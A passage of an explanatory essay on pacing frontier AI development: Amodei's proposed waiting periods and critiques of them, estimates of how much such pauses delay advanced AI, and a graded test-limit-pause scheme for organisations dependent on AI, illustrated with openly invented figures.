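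Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The objection about small models is the weaker one, because Amodei's testing rules are for frontier models. But a start-up trying to build a frontier model would bear the full cost, and Anthropic would have less competition if the start-up gave up. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by paying to test new entrants' models. Anthropic's stake in the rules is a good reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't show that they would fail to reduce risk.

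Amodei also opposes using federal law to override stricter state laws in most areas. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that compliance should not protect companies from being sued, and that liability alone would not keep AI safe.

### How much the announced delays change

Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends for everyone.

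Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

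| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The waiting periods have little effect in the model because researchers keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they are not independent because they come from the same model, whose builders expect rapid self-improvement. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to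 85.

A pause does more for oversight if people use it to catch up on checking, so its length is not the only measure of success. During the postponement, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests a large backlog. Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before a longer one is needed.

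### A graded response

Organisations can decide how they will respond to their own warnings without waiting for legislation. In the example below, a weak signal triggers a test, a failed test triggers a limit, and a second failure triggers a pause. The numbers are again invented.

| Step | Condition | Insurer's claims office | Software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | An indicator passes its level for action | A withdrawal drill within 30 days | A review surge test within 30 days |
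| Limit | The test fails | No further staff cuts and no new tasks for AI | At most 150 changes a month |
| Pause | A second test fails three months later | Staff take turns working by hand until they are back at full speed | No releases until reviewers pass |

All four of the insurer's indicators are past their levels for action, so it runs the drill. Suppose the drill fails because the backup supplier doesn't work. The limit imposes little burden, because it lets the office keep what it already has and only stops the exposure from growing.

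The pause is harder, because without the AI the insurer's 20 employees would process only 160 of each day's 1,000 claims. Five employees at a time could work by hand for 30 working days, until they can again process 20 claims a day each, while five temporary workers using the AI cover for them. Retraining everyone would take 120 working days and about two and a half person-years of temporary labour. The office could then process its 400 urgent claims a day without the AI, as long as regular drills kept employees in practice.

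The limit alone would have been enough if the insurer had acted while it still had 25 employees who could process 400 claims a day by hand. A late correction can even cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Silicon Valley Bank sold bonds at a loss to repair its finances, and its announcement of the sale started the run.

In the earlier example, the software team's one reviewer has 112 hours a month for 282 changes and catches 47 percent of serious flaws. Catching 70 percent would take about 45 minutes per change, which limits the team to 150 changes a month. Losing nearly half the company's output would give managers a good reason to hire a second reviewer or find a better automated checker. A second reviewer would provide enough hours to check all 282 changes at that standard, but managers would need more spare capacity to meet that standard during a surge.

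Each step should have a deadline and a named person responsible for it. It should go ahead unless a senior manager gives written reasons for stopping it, so that whoever wants to wait has to justify the delay. If an AI system is already doing serious harm, the organisation should go straight to a pause.

### False alarms and delay

In the earlier example of 1,000 organisations, only 16 of the 114 alarms were real. Suppose that 90 percent of the organisations heading for failure would fail a drill, as would 10 percent of the sound ones. Suppose also that the drill's errors are independent and that nobody repairs anything between drills.

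| Stage | Heading for failure | Sound | Share heading for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, so the organisation runs a test | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| First drill failed, so it faces a limit | 14 | 10 | About 60% |
| Second drill failed, so it must pause | 13 | 1 | 93% |

If the alarm alone led to a pause, 98 sound organisations would have to pause, compared with one under the graded rule. A step is worth taking when

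chance of failure × harm avoided > cost of the step

After the alarm alone, action is justified only if the harm it avoids is at least about seven times its cost. After two failed drills, the harm avoided needs to be only slightly more than the cost. In practice, the second drill would add less evidence than this calculation assumes, because a badly designed drill tends to produce the same wrong result twice.

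The graded rule misses more real cases. Of the 20 organisations heading for failure, four never set off the alarm and about three more pass one of the drills. The rule also takes four months to lead to a pause. If the 16 organisations that do set off the alarm fail at an even rate over the year, about five could fail in that time. A shorter gap between drills would reduce that number but give organisations less time to fix the problems found in the first drill.

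Managers can complain to the decision-maker at once about an unnecessary limit, but the harm from waiting is uncertain until the failure happens. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank faced the same imbalance, which is a reason to set deadlines beforehand. The right deadline depends on how much harm a failure would do and how quickly. Three months may suit a household insurer, but a hospital that cannot prescribe safely without its AI should have to repeat a failed drill within weeks.
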